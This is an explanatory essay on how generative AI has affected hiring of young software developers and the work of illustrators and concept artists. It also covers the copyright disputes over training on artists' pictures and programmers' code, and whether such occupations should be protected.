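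Software developers have followed the same pattern. ADP Research, part of the company that supplied the payroll records, found that employment of the youngest developers was 20 per cent below its late-2022 peak by July 2025. Employment was mostly flat for developers aged 26 to 30 and grew for older ones. By July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates these figures monthly, showed large declines among developers aged 22 to 25 and modest declines among the next-youngest group.

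The fall may therefore be moving into older age groups. Graduates who weren't hired at 23 in 2023 would be 26 now, so the hiring gap from the first years after ChatGPT is starting to appear in the next age group too. But the set of firms in the dashboard changes over time, so the two descriptions aren't strictly comparable.

Employers have reduced the number of young workers mainly by hiring fewer of them. Suppose a company has 100 young developers, and each year 30 leave or turn 26. If it hires only 20 replacements, it has 90 a year later without dismissing anyone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that since 2022, young workers in the most exposed occupations had become less likely to leave their employers, by at least as much as those in the least exposed occupations, so the employment gap between the two groups came from hiring.

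Base pay has moved much less than employment. Crane and Soto found no break in coders' average wages in 2022 either. For a while after ChatGPT's release, the base pay of the youngest developers even grew somewhat faster than that of older ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that firms may have cut back mainly on lower-paid recruits, which would raise the average without anyone getting a better offer. Autor and Thompson expect lower pay and possibly more jobs for junior engineers, roughly the reverse of what has happened so far. The data exclude bonuses and company shares, which can be a large part of a developer's income.

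### How much of this AI explains

Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, such as employing more graduates and allowing more remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for several such differences, using a set of firms they could follow from 2018. The table gives the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25.

| Adjustment | Gap in growth, November 2022 to June 2026 |
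|---|---|
| None | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All three together | 8 points, not statistically significant |

Adjusting for education makes the most difference, but it is hard to know whether to do so. If the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, the adjusted figure is better. But AI is particularly good at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach. If that is part of the reason an occupation is exposed, adjusting for education removes some of the effect of AI.

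The trend also started before ChatGPT. Employment of young people in exposed jobs boomed in the pandemic, when office work could continue from home, and began to fall back after mid-2020. The gap between the most and least exposed jobs has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points reversed the boom, returning the gap to its 2018–2019 level in late 2022. A simple return to normal should have stopped there, but the gap fell another 17 points.

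The payroll firms aren't typical of the country either. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was about 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in a large census survey. In professional, information and financial services, which include software companies, it was 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey. The disagreement comes mostly from schools, hospitals and government, so it casts less doubt on the figures for programmers than on those for young workers in general.

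Several findings do suggest that AI contributed to the declines. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Anthropic's Claude, while employment is flat or rising where people mostly work through tasks with it. Among young workers in the most exposed occupations, employment fell by about 19 per cent in the US states that use Claude most, and by less in the states that use it least. The gap is almost unchanged when all computer occupations are excluded, so a slump confined to the software industry can't explain it.

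None of this establishes a cause. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write in *No Widespread Displacement* that they can't yet answer the question definitively. According to the dashboard, the declines became statistically significant only in 2024 under the researchers' broadest set of adjustments, and the earlier declines probably had other causes. AI now seems to account for some of the fall in hiring of young developers, but not for most of the fall in 2022 and 2023.

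### Job adverts and layoffs

Job adverts support this reading. Crane and Soto cite figures from the recruitment site Indeed showing that US openings for software developers fell by more than half over 2022 and 2023, when AI could do little more than suggest snippets of code. The fall coincided with rising interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom in online services. Openings were then mostly flat from 2024, while coding agents improved, and had begun to edge up by early 2026.

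Counts of job adverts may overstate hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Wiles and Horton suggesting that AI makes adverts so easy to write that employers advertise more jobs but are less intent on filling them. Counts of developer openings also combine junior and senior jobs, so a flat total could hide a further fall in junior ones.

Evidence of layoffs is weaker. In the payroll data, workers of all ages have become less likely to leave their employers since 2022. However, a study of California unemployment claims by Hyman and colleagues found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in AI-exposed work. Both findings could be right, because California has an unusually large software industry.

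Employers may also be acting on what they expect AI to do. Hiring and dismissing people are both expensive, so, as Crane and Soto point out, a company that expects AI to take over some of its coding next year has a reason to stop hiring now, before the AI has saved it any work. If the company is wrong, it can start hiring again, but that will be little help to people who graduated in the meantime.

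### What illustrators report

The payroll data include salaried graphic designers and art directors, whose occupations are in the second most exposed group. They leave out freelance illustrators, who have no employer to report their pay.

The main recent evidence on illustrators is a survey that the Association of Illustrators, a British trade body, released in autumn 2026. Forty-six per cent of the 549 respondents had lost work because a client chose to use AI, according to *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* (Corrêa de Brito, 2026), a Brazilian report on the results. *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), a report in the Beijing newspaper 新京报, gives the share in the previous year's survey as 32 per cent.

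More than half of the respondents also said their income had fallen in the past 12 months, though not necessarily because of AI. Ocula's *Generative AI Has Taken Work From Almost Half of UK Illustrators* (2026) quotes the association as describing "lost commissions, tighter budgets, changing briefs", and budgets may tighten for several reasons.

AI is also changing the commissions that remain. More than 60 per cent of respondents had received a brief or a mood board (pictures showing the look a client wants) made with generative AI. Thirty-six per cent had been hired to copy an AI-generated picture. Clients might pay for a copy because the original has faults or can't be edited, or because they want to present the result as human work. The illustrator is still paid, but for drawing somebody else's idea, which makes it harder to follow the common advice to sell ideas instead of a style.

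Earlier figures were lower. In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a British union whose members include illustrators and translators, found that 26 per cent of the illustrators who answered its survey had already lost work to generative AI, and 37 per cent said AI had reduced the value of their income. The two organisations have different members, so the figures of 26, 32 and 46 per cent don't form a single trend, but the rise from 32 to 46 per cent is large.

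### Who answers these surveys

The Association of Illustrators opened its questionnaire, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, to any British illustrator, including those whom AI had not affected. The introduction lists effects that some illustrators already see, including lower fees, shorter deadlines and imitation of artists' styles. In it, the association also says it wants decision-makers to understand what is happening to the industry. An illustrator who has just lost a regular client to AI has a much stronger reason to respond than one who has had a good year.

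This could change the result a great deal. Suppose that 22 per cent of illustrators have lost work to AI and that they are three times as likely to answer the survey as the others. There would then be 66 responses from affected illustrators for every 78 from unaffected ones, and the survey would put the share who had lost work at 46 per cent. Nobody knows the real ratio of response rates, and it may be much closer to one. A larger sample recruited in the same way would have the same bias.

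The bias matters less for the comparison with 2025. If affected illustrators were about equally keen to answer in both years, the rise is probably real, though it could be bigger or smaller than 14 points. The question covers any work an illustrator has ever lost to AI, so someone who lost a single book cover in 2023 still counts in 2026. The share would therefore tend to rise even if clients switched to AI at a steady rate.

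The question does not distinguish between losing one cover commission and losing half a year's income. A Japanese survey that asked about income produced a much lower figure. The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* reports that about 12 per cent of manga artists, illustrators and other creative professionals had lost income to AI over the past year. Of all respondents, 9.3 per cent lost between 10 and 50 per cent of their income and 2.7 per cent lost more than half. Those affected said clients demanded shorter deadlines and lower fees, and often required them to use AI tools.

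In a survey by Britain's Association of Photographers, 58 per cent of respondents had lost work to generative AI, yet respondents' income had risen by 10 per cent in a year, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026). Commissions were also falling, so those who still had clients may have been doing larger or better-paid jobs. About 600 of the association's estimated 3,000 members answered, and the survey would have missed photographers who had given up and left the association.

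Illustrators leaving full-time work can distort average earnings in the same way. The Daily Cartoonist reports that median earnings rose for full-time illustrators in the United States and Britain in 2025 but fell for others, and that more illustrators were also taking jobs outside the field. If five full-time illustrators earn £10,000, £15,000, £25,000, £30,000 and £40,000, their median is £25,000. If the two who earn least take part-time jobs in a shop, the full-time median rises to £30,000, although nobody's fees have gone up.

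The organisations behind the British surveys also campaign on AI, so they have a reason to publicise the worst figures. Creative Boom's *Brave New World* describes a joint report in which the Association of Illustrators, the Society of Authors, the Association of Photographers and others urge the government to protect creators from unregulated AI. Still, the survey results are consistent with evidence from freelance platforms that clients have replaced some image work, and a large majority of the artists surveyed by Jiang and colleagues also said AI had reduced their opportunities to earn.

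### Concept artists in studios

There is very little employment data on concept artists. US occupational statistics have no separate category for them, so a fall in their number could go unnoticed in the figures for animators, designers and other artists. Outsourcing can hide losses too. If a studio sends fewer characters to an outside company, its own payroll doesn't change, and the jobs may be lost in another country.

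Most of the available evidence concerns changes in the work itself. SmarterArticles' *Who Draws the Next Gruffalo* (2026) cites a September 2026 report in Singapore's *Straits Times* about artists whose employers hired them to draw and then told them to write AI prompts. Such an artist still has a job and perhaps the same salary, so employment figures would show no effect. But the artist has lost the part of the work that took years to learn, and by Autor and Thompson's reasoning, the pay is likely to fall in time.

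Gallup's account suggests that artists use generative AI mainly in the early stages of a project, to experiment with ideas and go through versions quickly. Concept artists do most of their work in those stages, so an animator who uses AI this way may be doing without a concept artist.

Larian, by contrast, used AI for references while hiring more concept artists. One successful studio is weak evidence about the rest, particularly as its chief executive was answering critics at the time. Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) looked more broadly at US job adverts and found that postings for creative professionals had risen over six months and mentioned AI skills more explicitly. Adobe, which sells AI tools, calls this redistribution, not replacement. But the two counts were taken at different times of year, so seasonal hiring could account for some of the rise, and the category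 covers far more than concept art.

The interviews in This Week in Videogames give good reason to think that concept artists' jobs have become less pleasant. It isn't possible to say whether studios employ fewer concept artists than they would have without AI. Finding out would take records from studios and their outsourcing partners.

### Why artists' earnings look stable

National earnings data are less alarming than the surveys. In *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*, the economist Makridis summarises his 2026 study, which found no broad fall in US artists' earnings between 2017 and 2024. He thinks creative work is being reorganised. Artists may produce more versions of each piece and spend more time coordinating with others before their pay changes.

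This is compatible with serious losses among illustrators, partly because they are a small share of the people statisticians count as artists, a group that often includes musicians, actors, designers and photographers. If illustrators were 3 per cent of the group and their earnings fell by 20 per cent, the group's average would fall by only about 0.6 per cent (assuming illustrators earn about as much as the rest). A change that small would be hard to distinguish from normal yearly variation. Makridis's results depend on which occupations he counts as artistic.

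His measure of exposure adds to the difficulty because it uses the language-model scores from *GPTs are GPTs*, which count a task as only half exposed if it needs visual capabilities. A novelist can therefore count as highly exposed and an illustrator as much less exposed. If image generators take work from illustrators, the loss falls on the less exposed group, so comparing more and less exposed artists can miss it or even make the more exposed group look better off.

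The data also end in 2024. Since then, the share of British illustrators who reported losing work has risen by 14 percentage points, and image generators have improved a good deal. Annual earnings respond slowly anyway, because an illustrator may be paid this year for work ordered last year.

The most likely explanation is that the surveys overstate how many illustrators have lost work and the national figures miss most of the actual loss. Tax records for self-employed illustrators would make both easier to interpret, because they would include people who earned nothing from illustration and people who did not want to answer a questionnaire about AI.

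### How the next generation learns

A young programmer's loss of work is much easier to find in official statistics than an illustrator's, even if the illustrator's is as serious. A programmer who isn't hired misses out on a whole salary, while an illustrator usually loses work a piece at a time. For example, an illustrator who used to draw ten covers a year at £350 and now draws seven at £300 has gone from £3,500 to £2,100, a fall of 40 per cent, but is still an illustrator and may say so in a census.

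The age pattern in the payroll data suggests why experience protects programmers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish codified knowledge, learned from textbooks and manuals, from tacit knowledge, learned through practice and from more experienced colleagues. They had a language model score 7,514 job titles on how much each relies on the two kinds of knowledge. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and employment of experienced workers grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. Only the second result remains statistically significant after adjusting for education.

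The engineer at the online shop who knows the warehouse software's peculiarities learned them on the job. If the shop stops hiring graduates, it can rely on that engineer for years, but nobody else will be learning the same things. Each company also has a reason to hire engineers whom other companies have trained instead of training its own. If every company does this, experienced engineers will eventually become scarce and expensive. Employers may then start hiring beginners again, but people graduating now could wait a decade for that.

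Illustrators learn mainly on small commissions, such as leaflets and menus. When a client generates one with AI instead, beginners can lose work without any company deciding to stop hiring them, and no statistic counts the people who would have taken the job. Beginners can still practise alone and post their work online, much as young programmers can contribute to open-source projects. This work is unpaid, so those with savings or supportive parents can keep going for longer.

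When Julia Donaldson and Axel Scheffler published *Gruffalo Granny* in September 2026, Scheffler told the BBC that the rise of AI pictures was "worrying". SmarterArticles observes that he himself has little to fear. The original *Gruffalo* had sold more than 13.5 million copies by its twentieth anniversary, and a publisher is unlikely to generate the sequel's pictures with AI to save a few hundred pounds. The pressure is on illustrators who are still little known, as he was decades ago. Publishers may not notice the loss of these illustrators for years, because established ones will go on working.

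## Training on artists' pictures and programmers' code: consent and copyright

Many illustrators who lose commissions to AI also object that image generators learned partly from their pictures. Programmers wrote much of the code that language models learned from, and some have sued over it too.

### How developers collected the material

Early image generators learned from pictures on the open web. In 2022 LAION, a German non-profit, released a list of 5.85 billion links to pictures, each paired with a short description. The descriptions came from alt text, which website owners write for people who can't see a picture, and a program discarded pairs that did not seem to match. Artists who described their pictures carefully for blind visitors also made them more useful for training. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion on pictures from part of this list, and neither it nor LAION asked the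 artists for permission.

Most of the code came from GitHub. In the appeals court opinion in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Judge Miller (2026) repeats the account of the programmers who brought the case, that the coding assistant Copilot was trained on billions of lines of code, including "all available public GitHub repositories". Much of that code has an open-source licence, which lets anyone use or change it on certain conditions. One of the most common conditions is attribution, which means that any copy or adaptation must include the licence, with the author's name and copyright notice. Some licences also require anyone who distributes a modified version to release it on the same terms.

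Illustrators put portfolios online so that art directors will see them and commission similar work. Training a model on those pictures has little to do with that purpose. Training on open-source code is closer to what its programmers agreed to, since they expected strangers to reuse their code, though someone who chose a licence in 2012 was unlikely to have language models in mind. Some public code has no licence, and making it visible doesn't by itself give others permission to reuse it.

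Many programmers and commercial artists cannot license their work because they do not own the rights to it. An employer normally owns the code its programmers write, and a studio normally owns the characters its concept artists design. A bank could sell its code for training without asking the programmers who wrote it. Only 3 per cent of American developers are self-employed, so most payments for commercial code would go to companies.

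### The complaint and the replies

Illustrators complain that developers trained AI on their pictures without asking or paying them, that generated pictures don't credit them, and that the product now competes with them. In Adobe's survey, 48 per cent of illustrators and artists strongly agreed that AI should not train on artists' work without consent, compared with 40 per cent of graphic designers and 32 per cent of video professionals. In the largest group of respondents, who were open to AI but unconvinced, 86 per cent said it had been good for their work, yet 92 per cent opposed training without consent. Adobe benefits from this result because it advertises its own image generator as trained on licensed pictures.

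Programmers' strongest claim is to attribution, because many licences explicitly required it. Their claim to payment is weaker because they offered the code for free, although some required others to share their improvements in return. The complaint about competition matters more to a graduate who can't get hired than to an experienced engineer who works faster with a coding agent.

AI companies reply that a model learns from works without reproducing them. Training on a picture slightly adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the model, and most pictures can't be recovered from the finished model. Human illustrators also learn by studying other people's covers, and owe nothing for it. But developers have to copy the files to train on them, and models sometimes memorise what they are trained on. In 2023 researchers led by Nicholas Carlini tried to recover 350,000 of the most frequently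 duplicated training pictures from Stable Diffusion, and retrieved about a hundred nearly intact. The programmers' complaint against GitHub also includes examples of code that Copilot reproduced almost word for word.

The comparison with human learners also leaves out scale. A student who studies a hundred covers becomes one more competitor after years of practice, while a generator can compete for every cover commission at once. People have long accepted learning from artists' work without payment, partly because it had little effect on any one artist. It is reasonable to ask whether they would still accept it when the effect could be much larger.

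Developers can also point out that each work contributes very little. An illustrator with 500 of the 5.85 billion pictures in the LAION list supplied about one in 11.7 million, and would get about $8.50 if a developer divided $100 million equally among all the pictures. That is a good argument against expecting large individual payments, but not against paying artists as a group, because the generator could not exist without their pictures. The argument also fails when someone trains an add-on such as a LoRA on a single artist's work, since nearly everything distinctive about the result then comes from that artist.

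Finally, the public gains from cheap pictures and code. Goldberg and Lam think the harm to people who sell stock images may still justify some compensation, though they don't calculate whether society gained overall. A public benefit is a reason to allow training, but it doesn't mean artists should bear the losses, just as a road's usefulness doesn't mean its builders can take the land without paying.

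### Works, styles and harm to the market

Copyright protects particular works, not styles. Copying an illustrator's painting of a ferryman requires permission, but painting another hooded ferryman in the same colours and with the same loose brushwork does not. A current lawsuit is partly about this distinction. EVOX, a company that photographs cars, has sued several AI companies over about 104,000 of its pictures. According to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026), the defendants argue that their generators' output copies only a photographic "look".

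This limit matters most to illustrators who work in a commercial style, because their clients want the style and a generator can supply it without copying any one picture. Copyright in code is similarly limited. It covers the text of a program but not what the program does, so a competitor may write its own refund page that works exactly like the online shop's. But programmers could always imitate each other in this way, and few make a living from the look of their code.

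Even when an AI developer has plainly copied whole works, American law may excuse the copying as fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, the amount taken, and the effect on the market for the original. They could consider job losses under the last factor, but such losses are hard to fit into it.

The simplest harm is a lost sale, when a generated picture is so close to the original that people take it instead of buying a print. A second is the loss of licence fees. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argues in a court brief that training licences have robust markets and that harm to those markets counts. Two California judges rejected similar arguments in 2025, partly because the reasoning is circular, since a developer owes a fee only if training requires permission, which is the question the court has to decide.

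The situation of an illustrator whose client now generates menus is closer to dilution than to either of these. Dilution is the theory that a flood of AI work reduces demand for the originals even if none of it copies them. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria thought this argument would often succeed, but ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had not offered enough evidence. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided the same week, Judge William Alsup compared the theory to complaining that schools teach children to write well. The US government has sided with the AI companies, calling dilution "deeply flawed" in a September 2026 court statement (summarised in ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*).

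Goldberg and Lam's results are good evidence that AI pictures take sales from human-made ones, but weaker evidence that training on a particular artist's pictures caused that artist's losses. An illustrator of herons would have lost the same customers even if the developer had left that illustrator's pictures out of the training data, because other people's pictures of herons would have been enough to train the model. This is a problem for a legal test that considers each plaintiff's own work.

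### Rulings on text

Courts have so far ruled mainly on text. In the *Bartz* case, Judge Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that Anthropic's permanent library of pirated copies was not. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion after the finding that it had stored more than 7 million pirated books. That came to about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million eligible books. Anthropic paid because of how it obtained the books, so another developer could avoid the problem by buying them.

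The settlement also covered only books whose owners had registered them with the US Copyright Office in time. Freelance illustrators and open-source programmers often don't register their work, so many would receive nothing from a similar settlement.

In September 2026, a US appeals court ruled for the first time on AI training and fair use, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. Ross had used material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points from court decisions, to develop a competing legal search tool. Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* reports that the court upheld the finding of infringement. The ruling helps illustrators to the extent that it makes competition with the original work weigh against fair use. But Ross's tool found existing legal decisions and did not write new ones, and the ruling doesn't bind the courts in California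 and New York that are hearing the largest AI cases. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), from Authors Alliance, a group that supports wide access to written works, argues that the judges misapplied the rule against protecting an idea that can be expressed in only a few ways. That rule also matters for code, because there may be only a few sensible ways to write a short function.

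The next major decision may come in the cases that authors and newspapers have brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that both sides asked Judge Sidney Stein in September to rule without a trial, and that he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders in November. The image-generation companies Midjourney and Runway supported OpenAI. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) reports that eight more AI copyright suits were filed that month.

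### Pictures in court

The main case brought by illustrators, *Andersen v. Stability AI*, is almost four years old and has no trial date. The cartoonist Sarah Andersen and other artists are suing Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway for copyright infringement. Judge William Orrick will hear arguments on 29 September 2027 about whether the plaintiffs may sue on behalf of other artists and whether he can decide the case without a trial, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). He wrote that he did not expect to allow further delays.

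The artists also have a claim against Midjourney under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law. They object that the company circulated a list of thousands of artists whose styles its generator could imitate, which they say suggested that those artists endorsed Midjourney. This claim could protect an artist's name even though copyright can't protect the style. It would most help artists whose names people recognise.

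Film studios have a stronger claim about output because they own recognisable characters, which are easier to protect than a style. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025 over pictures of characters such as Darth Vader and Bart Simpson, and Warner Bros. later sued too. Midjourney says that training on the pictures was fair use. In September 2026 the court approved a procedure for Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers all the pictures and videos used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge approves a protocol*, 2026). Artists have rarely been able to learn so much about a commercial generator's training data, although these files will stay with the lawyers and their experts.

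A victory for the studios might do little for the people who drew the characters, because a studio could win damages for the use of its characters and still use AI to generate its next concept art. The studios' lead lawyer has said that they don't want to stop AI or close Midjourney, only to stop it copying their films and programmes, according to Сизов (2026), in *Midjourney*. Midjourney wants to know whether the studios use AI themselves, for instance to make storyboards or generate ideas. The judge limited the studios' disclosure to AI used for pictures and videos meant for consumers, and Midjourney objected to that limit.

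In Britain, Getty Images sued Stability AI over photographs from its collection. Getty dropped its claim about training during the 2025 trial because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. The High Court then rejected its argument that distributing Stable Diffusion in Britain meant distributing infringing copies, because the model doesn't store the photographs. Getty won a narrow trademark claim over generated pictures that included its watermarks. It took the copyright argument to the Court of Appeal in 2026, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* describes. Even a win there would not establish whether a developer may train in Britain without permission.

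### Code in court

The programmers in *Doe v. GitHub* based much of their case on the missing credit. An American law forbids removing copyright information, such as an author's name, from a work. They argued that Copilot broke this law by reproducing their code without its copyright notices. In September 2026 Judge Miller and two colleagues disagreed because, in their view, Copilot produces new works that never contained the notices, so it doesn't remove anything from an existing copy. They declined to consider whether Copilot's developers had removed notices while preparing the training data, because the programmers had not raised the point properly.

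Two claims for breach of contract remain, so a court could still find that the companies broke the terms of open-source licences. The case is unlikely to establish whether training on code is fair use, because none of the remaining claims is for ordinary copyright infringement.

Some advocates for programmers welcomed the ruling against the programmers. In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mullin (2026) writes that the claim would have stretched a narrow provision into a new source of liability. Artists have also had trouble with the same law. A judge dismissed a 3D artist's suit accusing Meta of removing copyright information from art used in training, but allowed the artist to try again, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*.

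### Permission, opting out and licences

The European Union has the clearest rule. Since 2019 its copyright law has let companies copy works they can lawfully access for computer analysis, unless the owner has opted out. For online material, the opt-out must be in a form that software can read. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training material. How far the copying exception covers generative AI is still in dispute.

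Illustrators cannot easily opt out of having their work used for training. An artist can put a notice on a personal website, but the same pictures may also be on the publisher's site, in an online bookshop and on fans' pages. Opting out also comes too late for models already trained on them. Requiring developers to ask permission first would avoid many of these problems, but developers would then have to find the owners of billions of pictures, many of whom are anonymous.

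British copyright law has an exception for computer analysis, but only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed allowing commercial training with an opt-out, as in the EU, but after protests from artists and musicians ministers stopped describing this as their preferred option. The United States leaves the matter mostly to fair use. Several senators introduced the COPIED Act in July 2024 to give creators more control. The Justice Department, by contrast, told Judge Stein that requiring paid licences would put American AI companies at a competitive disadvantage, according to *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief Urging Court to Find* (Albanese, 2026).

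Others think licensing is practical. Hendrix describes a brief in which the Human Consent Foundation and the talent agency Creative Artists Agency argue that it is. Getty and Adobe already offer generators trained largely on pictures they had rights to use. But a licence isn't always the kind of consent artists have in mind. Some contributors to Adobe's stock-image site complained that they had accepted its terms before image generators existed and could not withdraw their pictures from training.

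### Who owns what AI makes

A client who generates a picture with AI may be unable to stop others from copying it. The US Copyright Office refuses to register works made purely by AI, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to that position, Mills reports. The Office will register a person's own contribution, such as painting over a generated picture or arranging several into a comic, but it considers a written prompt alone insufficient. Under Britain's 1988 copyright law, by contrast, if a computer-generated work has no human author, the person who made the arrangements for it can own the copyright.

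This gives some American clients a reason to hire an artist. A game studio that hopes to sell toys of its ferryman character needs to stop other companies from selling them too, so it might pay a concept artist to draw the final design. A café doesn't have this reason if it doesn't care who else uses the picture on its menu.

The rule helps programmers less than it helps illustrators. The online shop keeps its refund code on its own computers, where competitors can't see it, so it loses little if nobody owns the parts a coding agent wrote. An illustration can't stay secret, because the client pays for it to publish it.

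### A generator trained only on licensed work

If every artist whose pictures helped to train a generator had agreed and been paid, illustrators would no longer have a complaint about consent or past pay, but the generator would still make book covers for a few pounds. Licensing would hardly change its price. If OpenAI spent $2 billion a year on licences, this would add about one cent to the cost of each of the 4 billion pictures its users make every week. In the earlier invented example, the publisher who faced a 10 per cent risk of rejection saved £65 by using AI, so an extra cent per picture would not change its decision.

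Artists could try to keep a licensed generator off the market by refusing to license their pictures, but in a commercial style almost all of them would have to refuse. Suppose a thousand artists draw in much the same way, and a developer needs pictures from only a hundred of them and offers each £500. An artist who refuses will still have to compete with the generator if a hundred others accept, so many would take the money. The developer would get its pictures cheaply, and all thousand artists would have a new competitor. A union might prevent this, but it would also have to persuade artists in other countries.

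Programmers have even less power to block these models by refusing consent. In 2023 the BigCode project released StarCoder, a model trained on permissively licensed code that programmers had a chance to withdraw. It performed about as well as an early version of the model behind Copilot. Training on test results also requires less human-written code than learning from examples alone.

Consent would still affect some of artists' future income. Artists might negotiate a royalty on each generated picture instead of a single payment, and AI developers might commission new drawings when the old ones look dated. Goldberg and Lam warn that driving out human artists could reduce the supply of original work to train on. But a developer could use one set of drawings to serve thousands of clients, so these new commissions would replace only a small part of those lost.

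Licensing could even speed up the replacement of illustrators, because some clients avoid AI out of concern about copyright or angry readers. In the same example, a publisher that faced a 20 per cent risk of rejection hired the illustrator. If a licensed generator cut that risk to 10 per cent, the publisher would switch to AI. The illustrator would earn something from the training pictures, but probably much less than the £350 fee for the cover.

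## Should some occupations be protected?

Even with licence fees for training data, most illustrators would still compete with cheap AI-generated pictures, so some artists want more direct protection. That protection could have different aims. Requiring publishers to hire a person to draw each cover would protect jobs, while paying illustrators who have lost commissions would protect incomes. A free studio or a grant that covers a year's rent would protect the activity of making pictures, whether or not anyone buys them.

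A worker can lose the job, the income or the activity itself and still keep the others. Artists whose employers now have them write prompts instead of drawing keep their jobs and salaries. A programmer who becomes a maths teacher gives up the job but keeps an income, and can still write code at weekends. So a good argument for protecting the activity may not justify protecting the job.

### Who needs help more

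In Britain, illustrators earn much less than most workers. CREATe, a copyright research centre, surveyed more than 1,200 visual artists and found that those who worked mainly as artists had a median self-employed income of £12,500 a year. The median British worker earned £34,963 in 2023, and a full-time minimum-wage job paid £23,795. The Art Newspaper's *UK artists earning as little as £7500 per year says new report* (2024) gives the same £12,500 for illustrators, compared with about £7,500 for painters. Other jobs raise the typical visual artist's earnings to £17,500, according to Culture Matters. Freelancers also lack the sick pay and employer's pension that a salaried programmer normally gets.

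American wages give a milder picture.

| Occupation | Median US wage, May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Software developers | $135,980 |
| Special effects artists and animators | $102,030 |
| Computer programmers (who mainly write and test code) | $100,390 |
| Fine artists, including painters, sculptors and illustrators | $55,490 |
| All occupations | $50,980 |

The typical artist earns slightly more than the typical American worker, according to these Bureau of Labor Statistics figures. But the figures exclude self-employed people, who probably include most illustrators. A concept artist on a studio's payroll may earn closer to what an animator does.

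AI didn't cause most of this poverty. British artists' self-employed income fell by 47.5 per cent in real terms between 2010 and 2023, and artists lost few commissions to image generators before 2022. Artists with low incomes also don't always live in poor households. In Visual Artists Ireland's *Artists Livelihoods Report* (2026), nearly half of respondents lived in households that earned less than the national median, about the same share as among all households. But according to Creatives Unite's *Ireland* (2025), more than 56 per cent of the artists in a state income scheme couldn't afford two or more basic items when the scheme began, compared with 15.7 per cent of the general population in 2024. These recipients had applied for help, so they may have been poorer than most artists.

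Poverty is a good reason to help people, but occupation is only a rough guide to who is poor. O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 27-1013.00* shows that in the American occupational category that includes illustrators, a tenth of workers earn $31,630 or less, while another tenth earn $144,210 or more, which is above the median for software developers. A scheme for all artists would pay both groups and give nothing to a cleaner earning £12,500.

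Programmers have a weaker case for protection than illustrators if the aim is to relieve poverty, but a stronger one if the aim is to cushion a sudden loss of income. A developer who loses a job paying $135,980 and finds another at the national median wage takes a pay cut of 62.5 per cent. In the earlier example, the illustrator's income from covers fell by 40 per cent, from £3,500 to £2,100. The developer is still much better off, but may have a mortgage that only the old salary could cover. Insurance against lost wages would not cover a graduate who has never found a programming job.

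It also matters what other work a person could do. Jiang and colleagues point out that artists often work outside salaried employment, which may make art more accessible to disabled people and to those who face discrimination from employers. A quarter of the artists in their survey were disabled, although the sample wasn't random. An illustrator or programmer who works from home because a disability prevents commuting can't simply take an office job if they lose that work.

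### The worth of the work

In a widely shared 2024 post, the writer Joanna Maciejewska complained that she wanted AI to do her laundry and dishes so that she could make art, not the other way round. Many artists agree that automation should begin with work people do only for the money.

*The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (Scripter, 2024) sets out an argument by John Danaher and Sven Nyholm that AI can deprive workers of achievement, which is part of what makes work meaningful. They judge an achievement by the value of the result, how far the worker caused it, how much the worker gave up by committing to it, and whether the worker chose to do it. AI can reduce the first three. For example, an art director who picks a forest from a dozen generated ones has contributed less to the result, and given up less for it, than a painter who spends twenty hours painting one.

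Danaher and Nyholm also distinguish between workers who supervise a machine, maintain it or follow its orders. A concept artist who generates silhouettes and then designs a character is supervising the machine. An illustrator whose client wants an exact copy of a generated picture is much closer to following orders, even though the copy may take skill and a long day.

This account also applies to software engineering. An engineer who spends two days finding out why the shop's refunds fail has achieved something too, and would lose that achievement if an agent found the fault in five minutes. Witiko makes much the same complaint about colleagues who used to enjoy writing code. An argument for favouring artists would also have to show that pictures are worth more than programs, which is hard to maintain for commercial work such as an insurance company's leaflet.

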